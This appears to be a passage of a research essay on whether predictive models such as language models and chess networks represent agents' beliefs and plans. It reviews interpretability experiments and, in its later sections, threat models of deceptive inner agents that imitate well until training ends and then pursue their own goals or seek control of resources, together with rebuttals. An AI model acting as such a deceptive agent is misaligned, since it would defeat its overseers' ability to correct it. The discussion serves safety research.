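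Kosinski reported that models from the GPT family solve standard false-belief stories about as often as young children do. In 2023, Ullman made small changes to the stories that would not confuse a person, and the models' performance fell sharply. This is a good reason to doubt that the models have a general way of working out what people believe. The models might still have internal variables for beliefs but set them by unreliable rules, as Othello-GPT does with the squares of its board.

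Training after the base phase improved the 13-billion-parameter model's performance on the passages it had handled worst, those that involved a false belief and didn't use the word "thinks". A result from an assistant may therefore overstate what the underlying model learned from prediction alone. This caveat applies to most of the experiments below that look inside language models, because they use assistants.

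### Where a model keeps a belief

One exception is *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026), which reports interventions on base models from three families, using texts of two or three short sentences. In one type of text, Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees Anna but not Ben. The model has to complete a sentence about what colour Carol thinks the cup is. The researchers randomised the order of the events so that repeating the last colour would be right only half the time, and always mentioned two colours so that a model couldn't succeed by copying the only one.

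Base models with about 3 billion parameters failed this test. The best, Qwen2.5-3B, got 87% right overall, but its accuracy depended heavily on whether the painter Carol saw acted first or last. Three models with 7 billion parameters succeeded in either order. The bias that Rivière and colleagues found can't explain this, because the question always contains "thinks" while the correct colour varies. But the models could have succeeded by following a simple rule, which is to find the name after "sees" and give the colour that goes with it. That rule works in all of these texts but would fail in a story where Carol learns about the new colour by smelling fresh paint.

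Steele and colleagues then looked for where a 7-billion-parameter model stores the answer. Suppose one text states that Anna believes the cup is blue, and a second is identical except that the colour is red. They searched for a small part of the model's activations, eight dimensions out of thousands, that would carry the colour. When they copied this part from the second text into the first at the moment of answering, the model's answer changed from blue to red. Copying random parts of the same size had no such effect.

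The part they found for stated beliefs also worked for beliefs the model had to infer from what a character saw, and vice versa. Each part kept 74% to 97% of its usual effect when used on the other kind of belief. So the model puts the answer in roughly the same place whether the text states the belief or implies it.

However, the same eight dimensions also control the model's answers about reality, nearly as strongly as its answers about beliefs. When the text says that Anna believes the cup is blue but it is really red, they hold whichever colour the question calls for. Another part of the activations, at the position of the question, separates belief from reality. Steele and colleagues call it a router. By replacing it with a router copied from another text, they could make the model answer a question about Anna with the real colour from the original text, not a colour from the other text.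 A different router made the model answer questions about reality with the colour Anna believed.

This is the best evidence of agent description in a base language model, because the experiments control for the obvious shortcuts and use interventions that change one thing at a time. The evidence supports a modest description, in which the model appears to work out Anna's belief from the text when a question requires it, instead of storing the belief separately. In a companion paper, Steele and colleagues also report that the same mechanism handles what is true in a fiction, in the past or in an imagined case. If so, the model has a general way of separating what is true in one context from what is true in another, and applies it to people's beliefs as well.

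### How a model looks a belief up

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, studied larger models, including versions of Llama with 70 and 405 billion parameters. All had further training to follow instructions, so the results don't cover base models. The researchers gave the models stories in which Bob fills one container with beer and Carla fills another with coffee, then asked what one character believes is in a container.

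In the proposed mechanism, the model first labels each character, container and drink by its order of appearance. Where the text mentions coffee, the model's activations store the labels "second character", "second container" and "second drink" together. When the question is about Carla and her container, the model looks back to where the matching labels are stored and retrieves "second drink". It then looks back again to retrieve the drink with that label.

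An experiment by Prakash and colleagues confirmed a surprising prediction of this account. They used a story in which the first drink is beer and the second is coffee, and the correct answer is coffee. A second story had new drinks and the reverse order, so the correct answer, tea, came first. They then copied the activations at the last token from the second story into the first. Copying from late layers changed the answer to tea, as expected. But copying from layers 34 to 52 changed it to beer, which is the answer to neither story. At that point the model must have been representing something like "the first drink", which it then looked up in the original story.

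They tested each step on 80 stories that the model had already answered correctly. Surface statistics about which drinks go with which people can't explain the pattern, because the labels have nothing to do with the drinks. But when the characters can't see each other, the same procedure would also answer "What did Carla pour?", which isn't a question about beliefs.

To test beliefs, the story adds that Bob can observe Carla. The model should then answer that Bob knows about the coffee, instead of "unknown". Prakash and colleagues produced this change by copying activations from a story where he can see her. They think the model forms a label for who can see whom and uses it to retrieve information about the observed character, though with only two characters they couldn't determine exactly what it retrieves. A network that works like this tracks which events each person perceived. That is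 close to a registration but falls short of a general ability to represent beliefs.

### Pushing a model towards a character's view

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, used a less precise intervention, also on assistants. In one of their stories, a barista, Noor, fills a jug with oat milk, and a colleague swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version of the story but not in the other. The researchers added one of two statements, that the jug contains oat milk or that it contains almond milk, and probed Mistral-7B-Instruct for whether the statement was true and whether Noor believed it.

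Many parts of the model carried information about what was true. Far fewer carried information about Noor's belief, although probes on some parts of the middle layers predicted it with over 80% accuracy. In these stories, her belief follows from whether the statement is true and whether the text says that she "does not see" the swap, so a probe would succeed on a network that combined those two cues. Combining them correctly is most of what tracking this particular belief requires, but the same network might fail to represent Noor's ignorance if the text said only that she was in the cellar.

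Zhu and colleagues next took the direction in the activations that best separated cases where Noor believed a false claim from the other cases. They shifted the model's activations along that direction while it answered questions about beliefs in new stories, and did the same with a second assistant, DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat.

| Model and push | Right when the character knows | Right when the character is mistaken | Right in both versions |
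|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, none | 95% | 33% | 31% |
| Mistral, random direction | 97% | 33% | 32% |
| Mistral, belief direction | 85% | 66% | 58% |
| DeepSeek, none | 73% | 47% | 37% |
| DeepSeek, random direction | 72% | 49% | 40% |
| DeepSeek, belief direction | 63% | 74% | 38% |

The push doubled Mistral's accuracy when characters were mistaken, and a random push had no effect, so the direction has some connection to beliefs. But the push was the same in every story, regardless of what the character had seen, so it can't have given the model a particular belief, as Steele and colleagues did when they changed blue to red. Mistral may already have distinguished the two versions of a story but answered too often according to what was true, and the push may have corrected that bias. For DeepSeek, the push raised accuracy on mistaken characters but lowered it on those who knew the truth,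 and the share of stories it got right in both versions hardly changed. The push seems to have made DeepSeek more likely to call characters mistaken in general.

### From beliefs to actions

The claim is that predictors will represent what agents want and believe because this helps to forecast what agents do. Steele and colleagues state that their texts do not test the link to forecasting actions. The researchers ask what colour Carol thinks the cup is, but not whether she will look for red paint to touch it up.

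A model can evidently have the information to answer a question about a character's belief and still not use it to predict what the character will do. Zhu and colleagues tested models on both kinds of question about mistaken characters. GPT-3.5 answered 69% of the belief questions correctly but only 19% of the action questions, while GPT-4 answered 98% and 81%. Both are assistants from 2023, and newer ones are much more capable. OLMo 2 showed a similar gap as a base model, handling false beliefs after "thinks" but not after "goes to get".

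In one experiment, Zhu and colleagues tested whether belief variables affect predicted actions. They found the belief direction using only questions about beliefs, then applied it to questions about actions. Mistral's accuracy on questions about mistaken characters rose from 30% to 40%, compared with 31% for a random direction. This suggests a weak connection, though the intervention was again the same in every story.

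Varying the goal as well would give stronger evidence, since Linda's ignorance of David's ambition should lead to different actions depending on what she wants. None of these experiments on language models tests beliefs and goals in combination. ToMnet comes closest, since it combined an agent's preferred object with what the agent could see, but its designers had given it separate parts for lasting traits and for the current state of mind.

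Research on language models has studied representations of goals less than those of beliefs or skill. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (2026) fine-tunes language models on the behaviour of an ideal assistant that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule as it receives feedback on the options it offers. In the fine-tuned models, probes could read these beliefs from the middle layers onwards, both before and after an update. The probes cannot establish whether the beliefs play any part in the models' predictions, a limitation stated in the paper. Since the models learned from an assistant that keeps such beliefs explicitly, the result is little evidence of what a base model would learn from ordinary text.

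### Faster or harder agents

Kralisch's argument implies that a predictor should represent agents most when they act about as fast as it does and are hard to predict. None of these experiments varies the agents' speed. Rabinowitz and colleagues used a neural network instead of a slower planning algorithm partly because they wanted ToMnet to make inferences quickly. But the agents it observes move one step at a time, and its predictions never arrive too late.

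Rabinowitz and colleagues did vary how random the agents are. In a preliminary experiment, each agent had fixed probabilities for its five possible actions and no goal. A parameter $\alpha$ set how evenly the probabilities tended to be spread. If ToMnet has seen an agent act $n$ times, and it chose the same action every time, the best forecast for that action is

$$\frac{\alpha + n}{5\alpha + n}.$$

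At $\alpha = 0.01$, seeing an agent take an action once justifies a 96% forecast that it will take the same action again, because nearly every agent in that population repeats one action. At $\alpha = 3$, one observation justifies a forecast of only 25%, and five observations of the same action justify 40%. ToMnet came close to these ideal forecasts in both populations, and its list of numbers for each agent reflected how often the agent had taken each action.

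This doesn't test Kralisch's idea, because the agents had no goals to represent and the extra difficulty came from randomness that no model could predict. A better test would use agents that pursue goals, and vary how much of their behaviour can be predicted only by knowing those goals. If the idea is right, a network should form a goal variable sooner for agents whose surroundings keep changing than for agents whose habits already make them predictable.

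## Evidence that predictive models plan while predicting planners

In a comment under *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked whether a language model might do its most useful thinking *in order to* predict what a person would say, or *via* predicting it. The loss function alone does not determine which. Thinking via prediction means copying the steps of human reasoning, which lead the model to correct conclusions for the same reasons that they work for people.

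Christiano suggested comparing a model's direct prediction of how a news story will turn out with its prediction of what a person would conclude after thinking through the question step by step. If the second forecast is more accurate, some of the model's ability comes from predicting human thought. He expected a mixed result, because a direct forecast can draw on a lot of tacit knowledge that people lack. He also thought that a good enough predictor would eventually have almost no use for copying human steps. But he expected AI to transform the world well before then, so he regarded the question as empirical.

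His comparison applies to reasoning that a model writes out. The same question arises when researchers find a plan inside a single forward pass. The network may be predicting the modelled agent's actions by planning as that agent would, which is agent emulation, or it may be using its own planning to make the forecast. A chess commentator plans in this second way, without copying the player's planning, when she spots a checkmate that the player has missed and predicts that the player will keep missing it.

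### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a search program. The search tries moves and replies, returns most often to the promising ones, and plays the move it has visited most. The network suggests which moves to try. The network can also play without the search, since a single forward pass gives a probability to every legal move.

The network learned these probabilities from the results of earlier searches. As Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, explain, the target for each position is $v(m)$, the share of the search's visits that went to move $m$, and training minimises

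$$-\sum_m v(m)\,\log p(m),$$

where $p(m)$ is the network's probability for the move. This is log loss with a planner as the thing to predict.

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) tested the network on about 22,500 puzzles that it could solve but a weaker version could not. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn captures it, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. If the network looks ahead, it should use information about h4 when it chooses the knight move, even though the rook doesn't reach that square until White's next move.

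The network keeps a separate list of numbers for each square, which makes this easy to test. Jenner and colleagues made a small change to each board that strongly affected the network's choice but hardly affected the weaker version's. They then copied the numbers for one square from the altered run into the original one. When they did this in layer 10 for the square of the follow-up move (h4 in the example), the log odds of the winning move fell by 1.88 on average, enough to take a probability from 50% to 13%. Excluding the altered square and the square of the first move, which matter for obvious reasons, the most influential other square lowered the log odds by only 0.55.

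One attention head in the chess network, a component that moves information between squares, often carried information from the square of the follow-up move back to the square of the first move. Setting one number in this head to zero, out of about 1.5 million attention numbers in the network, lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. Probes identified the square of the follow-up move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on an untrained copy of the network.

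This is strong evidence of look-ahead in difficult positions, but it does not show how often the network looks ahead in ordinary ones. Jenner and colleagues also did not test whether the network compares different lines of play. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, tested this on 609 puzzles in which two moves were about equally good. Disrupting the follow-up in one line often made the network more likely to choose the other. Cruz also found faint traces of moves up to seven ahead, counting both players' moves.

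However, which parts of the network mattered depended on details such as whether successive pieces landed on the same square and whether the line ended in checkmate. Cruz could not determine whether the network was planning or matching sophisticated patterns. Othello-GPT finds most legal moves with hundreds of separate pattern detectors, so this network may well use a large collection of rules for common tactics.

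Leela's training also makes it hard to tell whether the network emulates the search it was trained to predict or looks for the best move by its own methods. The search is designed to win and is very good at it, so the move it chooses is nearly always the best one, and either kind of network would represent the same follow-up. The network is therefore only a partial test of agent emulation. Its results show that training on a planner's choices can produce look-ahead within a forward pass, but nobody has found a copy of the search's long sequence of visits inside it.

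Sandmann and colleagues worked out which move each layer of the network would choose if it were the last. In many puzzles, the middle layers favoured the winning move, but the final output replaced it with a quieter move. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles", 87% of which involved a sacrifice. The look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues had found still operated in these puzzles. When Sandmann and colleagues pushed the network's activations away from safe play, it solved 71.7% of them.

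When the researchers ran the search on these positions, it gave an average of 93.1% of its visits to the winning move, so the network mispredicted the search when it chose safer moves. The network's look-ahead had found the winning move, but later layers changed the output to a safer one.

A network that faithfully emulated the search would have kept the sacrifice. Leela's network seems to combine its look-ahead with a general tendency to predict safe moves, which are probably best in most positions in its training data. On this reading, the network plans in order to predict, using look-ahead as one source of evidence.

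### What playing strength shows

A predictor can play strong chess, but strong play alone doesn't show whether it plans. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) took positions from 10 million human games and used Stockfish 16, a search-based chess engine, to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move. They trained transformers on these 15.3 billion estimates. To play a game, a simple outer program uses the transformer to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move, then plays the move with the highest estimate.

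The largest transformer, with 270 million parameters, reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess. It solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, only 1.33% of which started from positions in its training data, so memorising positions can't explain its success. It was still an imperfect copy of Stockfish, which solved 99.8% of the puzzles with the time limit used to produce the training data.

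Ruoss and colleagues describe their transformers as playing without explicit search, meaning that no program outside the network looks ahead. Jenner and colleagues point out that the network resembles Leela's in design and strength, so it may also have learned to look ahead internally.

An experiment on depth fits this possibility but does not confirm it. Ruoss and colleagues trained small transformers with the same number of parameters but different numbers of layers:

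| Layers | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| 2 | 54.7% |
| 4 | 40.5% |
| 8 | 79.5% |
| 16 | 81.3% |
| 32 | 79.5% |

A network that computes look-ahead one step at a time would need several layers, and the deeper networks did much better. But recognising complicated patterns can also take several layers, and it is unclear why two layers did better than four.

The strongest transformer also did not reliably choose the quickest checkmate, a weakness that a planner would be unlikely to have. Ruoss and colleagues labelled every forced checkmate as a 100% chance of winning, however many moves it would take. When several moves led to forced mate, the labels gave the outer program no basis for choosing the quickest, and on the next turn it might start on a different route. In one game, a smaller version could have forced mate in three moves but chose a move that would take five. Some winning positions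 ended in draws. The transformer forecast Stockfish's evaluation of each move separately and carried no plan from one turn to the next.

What a predictor learns also depends on how much of the planner's computation its training data include. When Ruoss and colleagues trained a small transformer only on the move that Stockfish would choose, it solved 65.7% of chess puzzles, compared with 83.3% for one trained on Stockfish's estimates for all the moves. They attributed most of the gap to the amount of data, since each position has about thirty legal moves to estimate but only one chosen move. An experiment with equal amounts of data largely confirmed this. Game records usually contain only choices, so a network that predicts them gets far less information about each decision than the transformer trained on estimates did.

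### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

The best-known example of planning in language models comes from poetry. Lindsey and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes rhyming couplets. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers broke the model's activations down into features, components that each tend to respond to one concept. Features for "rabbit" were active at the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second.

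When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed these features, the model began a line that suited "habit" instead. When they inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 other poems, the model ended its line with the corresponding word 70% of the time, often changing the rest of the line to lead up to it.

Haiku may not be choosing a rhyme and working backwards, as a poet does. Inferring the rhyme early would help a model predict finished poems even if it did no planning, because the rhyme a poet has in mind affects the words that come before it. The model could forecast the next word by weighing the possible rhymes, just as it could forecast a chess move by weighing the player's possible goals.

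A variable for the rhyme could therefore be an agent description that represents what the poet intends. During training, the poet has already written the line, and the network only has to guess its ending. When the model generates its own poem, there is no poet whose intention it could guess. Its forecast of the rhyme now influences the words it writes, which make the rhyme more likely, so the forecast works as a plan. Evidence of emulation would have to include more of the poet's process, such as trying a rhyme, finding that no sensible line leads to it, and giving it up.

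Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, looked for planning in simpler sentences, using the Qwen-3 family of open models. They count something as planning only if an internal representation of a later word causes the model to produce both that word and suitable words before it. Reading the later word with a probe isn't enough, because a probe could easily predict the future outputs of a model that always counts 0, 2, 4, 6, even though that task needs no planning.

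In one test, language models had to continue "Someone who handles financial records is". The right article is "an" only because the next word is "accountant". Models with up to 1.7 billion parameters always chose "a", while the 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it. The models that succeeded had features for "accountant" active before they produced the article. Removing such features made these models worse at choosing "an", and amplifying them in models that had failed made those models much better at it.

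Choosing "an" because "accountant" will follow is planning by Hanna and Ameisen's definition, but people don't need to deliberate to write "an accountant". The network anticipates "accountant" because that word determines the article before it. This planning is the network's own method of prediction, and it would work equally well on text generated by a simple program.

The results for couplets were weaker. The larger Qwen models rhymed more than half the time and often identified a rhyme in advance, but they seldom used it to shape the line. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports a similar result for Gemma-2-2B, which improvised on a poem where Haiku had planned. Gemma's poem was still valid, so a good rhyme alone does not show that a model planned it.

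By contrast, *What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence of planning in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Steering a model's activations could change the rhyme it produced or its answer to a question. The two sets of results may be compatible, because steering tests whether a model can use a representation of a later word, not whether it normally relies on one. Hanna and Ameisen also got the Qwen models to plan more by steering them towards particular words in prose.

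*Where's the Plan?* (2026) compared the information that probes detect in a model with the information that affects its output. In three model families, probes at the end of the first line detected more information about the coming rhyme in larger models. But changing that information affected the output only in models of particular sizes and designs.

Most of these language models were further trained as assistants, which might have taught them to plan. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B on short programming exercises. Both could plan, and the further training seemed to refine the planning rather than create it. Training on prediction alone can therefore produce some planning. However, the model improvised on other exercises, and the paper found no clear rule for when it planned and when it improvised.

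The model sometimes planned towards a wrong answer. It may have planned badly, or it may have been predicting a programmer's mistake. A base model that predicts programmers' code well should sometimes predict their mistakes and write code that leads up to them. To tell which explanation is right, one would have to know whose code the model was predicting and which mistakes that person makes.

### Optimisation without an agent

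A predictor can also contain an optimisation process when its data contain no agents. Jenner and colleagues cite two 2023 papers by von Oswald and colleagues as examples of learned optimisation. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*, one of the two, describes a network that carries out steps of gradient descent during its forward pass, in addition to the gradient descent that trained it.

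A simple case shows how this can work. Suppose that each sequence consists of pairs of numbers, $x$ and $y$, where $y = wx$. The value of $w$ is the same throughout a sequence but differs between sequences. To predict the next $y$, the network has to estimate $w$ from the earlier pairs. It could start from $w = 0$ and take a step that reduces half the sum of the squared errors on those pairs. With a step of size $\eta$, the forecast for a new $x$ is

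$$\hat{y} = \eta \sum_i y_i\,(x_i\, x).$$

This is a sum over earlier pairs in which each $y_i$ has a weight that depends on $x_i$ and the new $x$. A simplified form of attention computes this kind of sum, and additional layers can take further steps. If the earlier pairs are (1, 2), (2, 4) and (−1, −2), then $w$ is 2 and the correct forecast for $x = 3$ is 6. With $\eta = 0.1$, one step gives 3.6, two steps give about 5.0, and three give about 5.6.

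Nothing in these sequences has a goal, so the optimisation can only be the network's own method of predicting well. An optimisation process inside a predictor is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the predictor is emulating an agent. Jenner and colleagues also note that work of this kind has used simple tasks that a single algorithm can solve, and that learning from examples is quite different from looking ahead. It is uncertain how much of this applies to large language models trained on ordinary text.

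### Predicting weak and strong planners

Researchers could test whether a network does its own planning or reproduces another planner's by having it predict a planner with a known flaw. Suppose a white knight can take a pawn and would then attack both black rooks, but a black bishop at the far end of a diagonal guards the pawn. A strong program's search finds that the bishop would capture the knight, so the program leaves the pawn alone. A weak program runs the same search but ignores captures by distant bishops, so it calculates that taking the pawn will win a rook, and takes it.

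A network trained on games by both programs, with the players named at the top, should learn to predict different moves for them in this position. It could do so in several ways, which differ in the later move that the network would represent when predicting the weak program:

| How the network predicts the weak program | Later move it represents |
|---|---|
| A rule learned from past games | none needed |
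| Its own planning, adjusted for the program's weakness | bishop takes knight |
| Emulation of the weak program | knight takes rook |

This is a false-belief test for plans, because the weak program acts on a wrong expectation, like the man who looks for his wine in the garage. The experiments with Leela could not separate the planner's expectations from the best line of play, because the two were nearly always the same.

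Researchers would have to intervene on the network's representations of these later moves as well as probe for them, as Jenner and colleagues did. If the network emulates the weak program, erasing "knight takes rook" should make it less likely to predict that the weak program will take the pawn, since the weak program takes the pawn to win a rook. Erasing "bishop takes knight" should hardly change that prediction, but it should make the network more likely to predict that the strong program will take the pawn.

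The forecasts would give another clue. A network that finds the best move and then allows for a lack of skill can predict that the weak program will go wrong more often, but it would need extra rules to predict *how* the program will go wrong. Kulveit suggests that emulation is often the simplest way to predict systematic mistakes, but here that might depend on the number of programs. For one weak program, a rule about bishops would be enough. For hundreds of programs with different blind spots, a shared planner that takes the blind spot as an input would need fewer bits, like the planner on the grid that took beliefs as an input. Researchers could vary the number of programs in the training data and see whether emulation appears as the number grows.

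The test positions would have to be new, and the game records should leave out the result. In the discussion of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, the commenter titotal argued that a GPT trained on human chess games would only learn to play human chess. Tom Shlomi replied that if the records named the winner before the moves, a good enough predictor could play at a superhuman level when told which side would win. For the same reason, a network given "White wins" could predict moves better by doing its own look-ahead, beyond what the player did. It should then give a lower probability to White losing a knight for a pawn, even if the player would not have seen the danger.

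The same experiment could later use human players instead of programs. Ruoss and colleagues mention Maia, a project that trained networks on 12 million human games to predict moves at different skill levels. Human players would be a harder test, because the same beginner may notice the bishop in one game and overlook it in the next. With programs, researchers know exactly what each player predicted would happen and can check whether the network represents the same prediction.

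## Whether a predictor that models agents becomes one

Leela's chess network learns to look ahead during training because this helps it predict a search program's choices. It does not act to influence those choices, as a goal-directed predictor might. Learning to model agents well does not obviously give a predictor goals of its own.

The writer janus, who proposed the term "simulator", argued that a system trained to predict can simulate agents with any goal, pursued well or badly, without having that goal itself. This claim, which janus called the prediction orthogonality thesis, is only about what is possible, so a network that can model every goal might still have one of its own.

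### Plain prediction as the default

In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) broadly accept the thesis and ask what training is likely to produce. They consider a language model that can do many tasks at least as well as people. They rule out a loose collection of heuristics, because predicting people should take some optimisation. This step seems hasty, since local rules account for much of Othello-GPT's performance. The remaining candidates include a model that simply predicts and one that tries to get a good score, perhaps over many predictions. Another is a deceptive agent, which has a different goal and predicts well during training only so that training won't change that goal.

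Their main reason for expecting plain prediction is that it is a simple goal. Every candidate needs a good model of the world, so the candidates differ mainly in the second term of

$$L(\text{world model}) + L(\text{goal} \mid \text{world model}).$$

Once a network has a world model, the goal "give the most likely continuation" takes few bits to add, so a deceptive agent with some other short goal saves few bits by comparison. The goal "satisfy human preferences" would take many more bits, so a deceptive agent would have a much larger advantage over a network with that goal.

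A predictor also has to specify which stream of data it is predicting, such as whatever appears on certain websites from 2015 to 2022. Hubinger and colleagues call this its camera. A deceptive agent could work out which data it was meant to predict as it went along, but it would need a camera for its own goal, such as a count of paperclips if it wanted paperclips. They think the likelihood of deception depends mostly on which camera is simpler, and suggest collecting training data as simply as possible. As with the compactness argument, this matters only as far as training favours short descriptions, which gradient descent does at best indirectly.

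Two of their other reasons don't depend on description length. The first is that log loss scores each token separately, so it doesn't directly reward a network for having goals about what comes later. The second is that a deceptive agent would have to understand its own situation, and a network gains little from that understanding at first. They expect the second reason to weaken, since a network that understood how it worked could better predict text by and about AI systems.

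There is also an argument that a predictor with a weak goal would tend to lose it. Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea. She could become consistent by ranking the drinks, or she could stop caring about drinks and care only about giving a fixed response to each offer. The second option, called conditionalisation, would leave her behaviour unchanged. A pure predictor already works this way, because it gives the probabilities that fit each input and has no preferences about what happens in the world. A slight preference for stories in which gamblers win would conflict with its forecasts for all the stories in which they lose. Dropping the preference would be a much smaller change than revising those forecasts.

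This argument assumes that training gets close to pure prediction. It is also weaker where more than one forecast would come true once published, as with the bank failures, because a slight preference could then determine which one the predictor gives without reducing its accuracy. Outside selection could also work against conditionalisation. If people keep and copy the systems that earn the most money, systems with preferences about the world may spread faster than indifferent ones.

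### Reusing the machinery

People plan years ahead, so a network that predicts them well may need machinery for long-term planning. Hubinger and colleagues expect pretrained language models to have such machinery, even if the models use it only to predict the next token. Later training could then repurpose it.

Suppose a network has a component that takes a goal and a situation and returns the action a person would probably choose. When the network reads a story about Linda, the goal comes from the story. If later training fixed the goal and sent the action straight to the output, the network would be choosing actions to achieve that goal. This could be a much smaller change than building a planner from scratch.

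Hubinger and colleagues consider what happens when a predictive model is trained further with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate the model's answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The result might still be a predictor, but one that predicts what a very helpful person would write. They call this the RLHF conditioning hypothesis, because the training would act like an unseen prompt. They consider it plausible but uncertain, and describe two ways it could fail. Training might start from a prediction of a helpful person and then remove everything except that person's core planning, because the network no longer has to predict anyone else. Or training might produce an agent with a simple goal that works out what the raters want, because such an agent might take fewer bits to describe fully than a helpful person.

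The proposed remedies follow from the first of these. Developers could mix ordinary text prediction into the later training, or penalise the model when its probabilities move far from the base model's. With either change, training would favour keeping the rest of the network's predictive ability.

The reuse argument depends on the predictor having planning machinery to reuse, and it may have little. Researchers have found look-ahead of a few moves in chess networks and representations of an upcoming rhyme in language models, but both fall far short of the planning a person does for a career. A network that represents people's goals but otherwise relies on learned associations would have less to repurpose. However, a language model can also plan by writing out its reasoning, and later training can reward the written plans that work.

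### Planners inside an imitator

Cohen and Hutter (*AI Magazine*, 2025) reject arguments that a planner inside a predictor could start to pursue its own ends without any such later training. They also reject the argument that optimal behaviour is simpler to learn than human behaviour. They point out that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, so an imitator that did would be imitating humans very badly. In their view, anyone who predicts this has to explain how training for good imitation would lead to it.

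One argument, from a 2008 essay by Yudkowsky, is that good prediction sometimes requires deciding where to direct attention. A component that makes these decisions has the goal of predicting accurately. Most goals are easier to achieve by controlling all available resources, so the component would try to control them.

Cohen and Hutter reply that the component needs a model of what its decisions do. Everything it has influenced so far lies inside the computation of a single prediction, so a model that covers only this computation fits its whole history. A model in which its decisions also affect the outside world fits equally well but is more complex. They argue that the predictor's detailed model of the Earth, even if it includes the computer the predictor runs on, is not enough, because it describes only what the component will in fact do. To choose, the component also needs to represent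 what would follow if it did something else, and connecting each possible choice to the state of one particular computer makes the model longer.

This reply works fairly well for a base model in training, although it relies on the same preference for short descriptions. It is weaker for a simulator, because once a network's outputs are fed back into it, each computation affects the inputs of the next. Hubinger and colleagues raise the related worry that a network that manages its own computation efficiently might come to treat the rest of the world as another computing resource. They think it would be very hard to tell from behaviour whether a network draws the boundary between its own computation and the rest of the world in the right place.

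Another argument, from a 2023 post by Yudkowsky, is that if a network can simulate people working out how to reach their goals, some part of it must be able to do the same. In Cohen and Hutter's version, this subroutine then discovers that controlling humanity is the best way to reach its goals.

They answer that such a subroutine takes a goal, a set of available actions and an account of what the actions do, and returns a plan. If the network is imitating someone who wants to manufacture computers, the plan might consist of keystrokes that send emails and move money. The network uses the plan only to predict what that person will type, and nobody sends the emails. For the plan to affect the world by itself, the subroutine would have to plan over values in the computer's memory, and none of the people the network imitates act that way.

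This reply holds for a network whose outputs don't trigger any actions. If developers connect the network to an email account, the account will send whatever the network predicts. The system would then carry out the imitated person's plan, with that person's goals and limits. This could cause harm if the person is a fraudster, but it would not give the network a goal of its own. The reply also does not answer the reuse argument, because later training could supply the subroutine with new inputs.

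The third argument adapts *Risks from Learned Optimization*. Cohen and Hutter point out that the paper's examples concern reinforcement learning, not imitation. In this argument, an agent inside the network has a goal and knows that training will alter it if the network predicts badly. The agent therefore lets the network imitate people until training ends, and then pursues its own goal.

Cohen and Hutter first reply that such an agent would have to believe that it exists beyond the next update to the network's parameters, and its task does not require this belief. They then argue that training would gradually remove the agent. The network must already have a part that works out what a human would do, and during training the agent is useful only for passing on that part's answer. Passing on an answer doesn't require an agent, so they expect training to replace it with something constant or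 put its parameters to better use.

A small calculation shows what this second reply depends on. Suppose the agent controls a gate $g = \sigma(z)$, a number between 0 and 1. The imitating part gives the correct token probability $p$, the agent's alternative gives it $q$, and the network's output is $g\,p + (1-g)\,q$. With natural logarithms, the gradient of the loss is

$$\frac{\partial\,\text{loss}}{\partial z} = -\,\frac{g(1-g)(p-q)}{g\,p + (1-g)\,q}.$$

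With $p = 0.5$ and $q = 0.1$, the gradient through the gate has size 0.33 when the gate is half open but only 0.00008 when $g$ is 0.9999. The loss therefore does little through this gate to remove an agent that nearly always passes on the human answer. Removing it would require competition for its parameters or a separate penalty on large parameters.

Cohen and Hutter expect such competition. They compare the agent to a network that learns to name the subject of images and the artist of audio files, and then trains only on images. Its ability to name artists will degrade as its parameters specialise. But they say this argument depends on the network's design, and they put less weight on it than on their others. The argument makes a lasting hidden agent less likely but doesn't rule one out.

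### When outputs become inputs

A base model's training text is fixed, but the next model's training text includes text people wrote using the first model's answers. Suppose a model explains a formula particularly clearly. Its users repeat the explanation in papers and blogs, the next model trains on these, and minimising log loss reinforces whatever computation produces the same explanation. Over several generations, training could favour computations whose outputs lead people to write text that matches them.

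Nobody has to intend this, and it resembles evolution more than planning. Within one training run, the text is fixed, so gradient descent can't reward a forecast for changing it. The resulting network might keep giving the explanation even if people stopped copying it, just as the miswired thermostat keeps cooling a cold room. Faster feedback, such as from live web access, might also lead models to recognise the effects of their own outputs, but this is speculative.

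Feedback is much faster when a simulator runs on its own outputs. In *How are simulators and agents related*, Kralisch guesses that simulations left to run tend to settle into agent-like patterns. Letting models talk to each other without a task is a rough test of this guess.

Base models do not support the guess that a predictor that models agents becomes one. When researchers connected Mistral Nemo and Llama 2 13B with no instructions, most conversations began coherently and then got stuck repeating a short phrase. The repetition is stable but serves no goal. A predictor might also be expected to behave this way, since a phrase that has already appeared five times in a row is likely to appear again.

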